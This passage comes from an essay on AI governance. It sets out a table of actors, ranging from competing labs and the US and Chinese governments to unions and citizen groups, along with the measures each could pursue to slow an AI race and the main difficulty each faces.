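As in the game with two labs, adding an actor can reveal a remedy even when nothing else changes. A real regulator might still refuse to act, but including one lets a writer consider the remedy.

| Actors who decide | Measures that come into view | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Competing labs | Mergers, shared aims, more trust between rivals | Nobody outside can enforce them |
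| US and Chinese governments | National projects, export controls, threats of sabotage, joint limits on training | Everyone else depends on two leaders |
| Chip suppliers and host countries | Conditions on chips, land or electricity, and neutral inspection | Larger countries can retaliate |
| Legislatures and local voters | Licences, disclosure rules, protection for whistleblowers, refusal of building sites | Laws can be slow, and projects can move |
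| Lab employees and unions | Refusing work, warning the authorities, bargaining over automation | Employers may find replacements |
| Hospitals, utilities and employers | Repairing software, preparing for outbreaks, adopting AI more carefully | None of this limits what labs build |
| Representative groups of citizens | Binding rules on what AI systems may do | A company or government has to give up power first |

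Some of the measures in the lower rows could make those in the upper rows more likely. Plan A starts with a president who thinks racing is too dangerous. That president would first have to win an election, and would need someone inside a lab to explain what the newest models can do.
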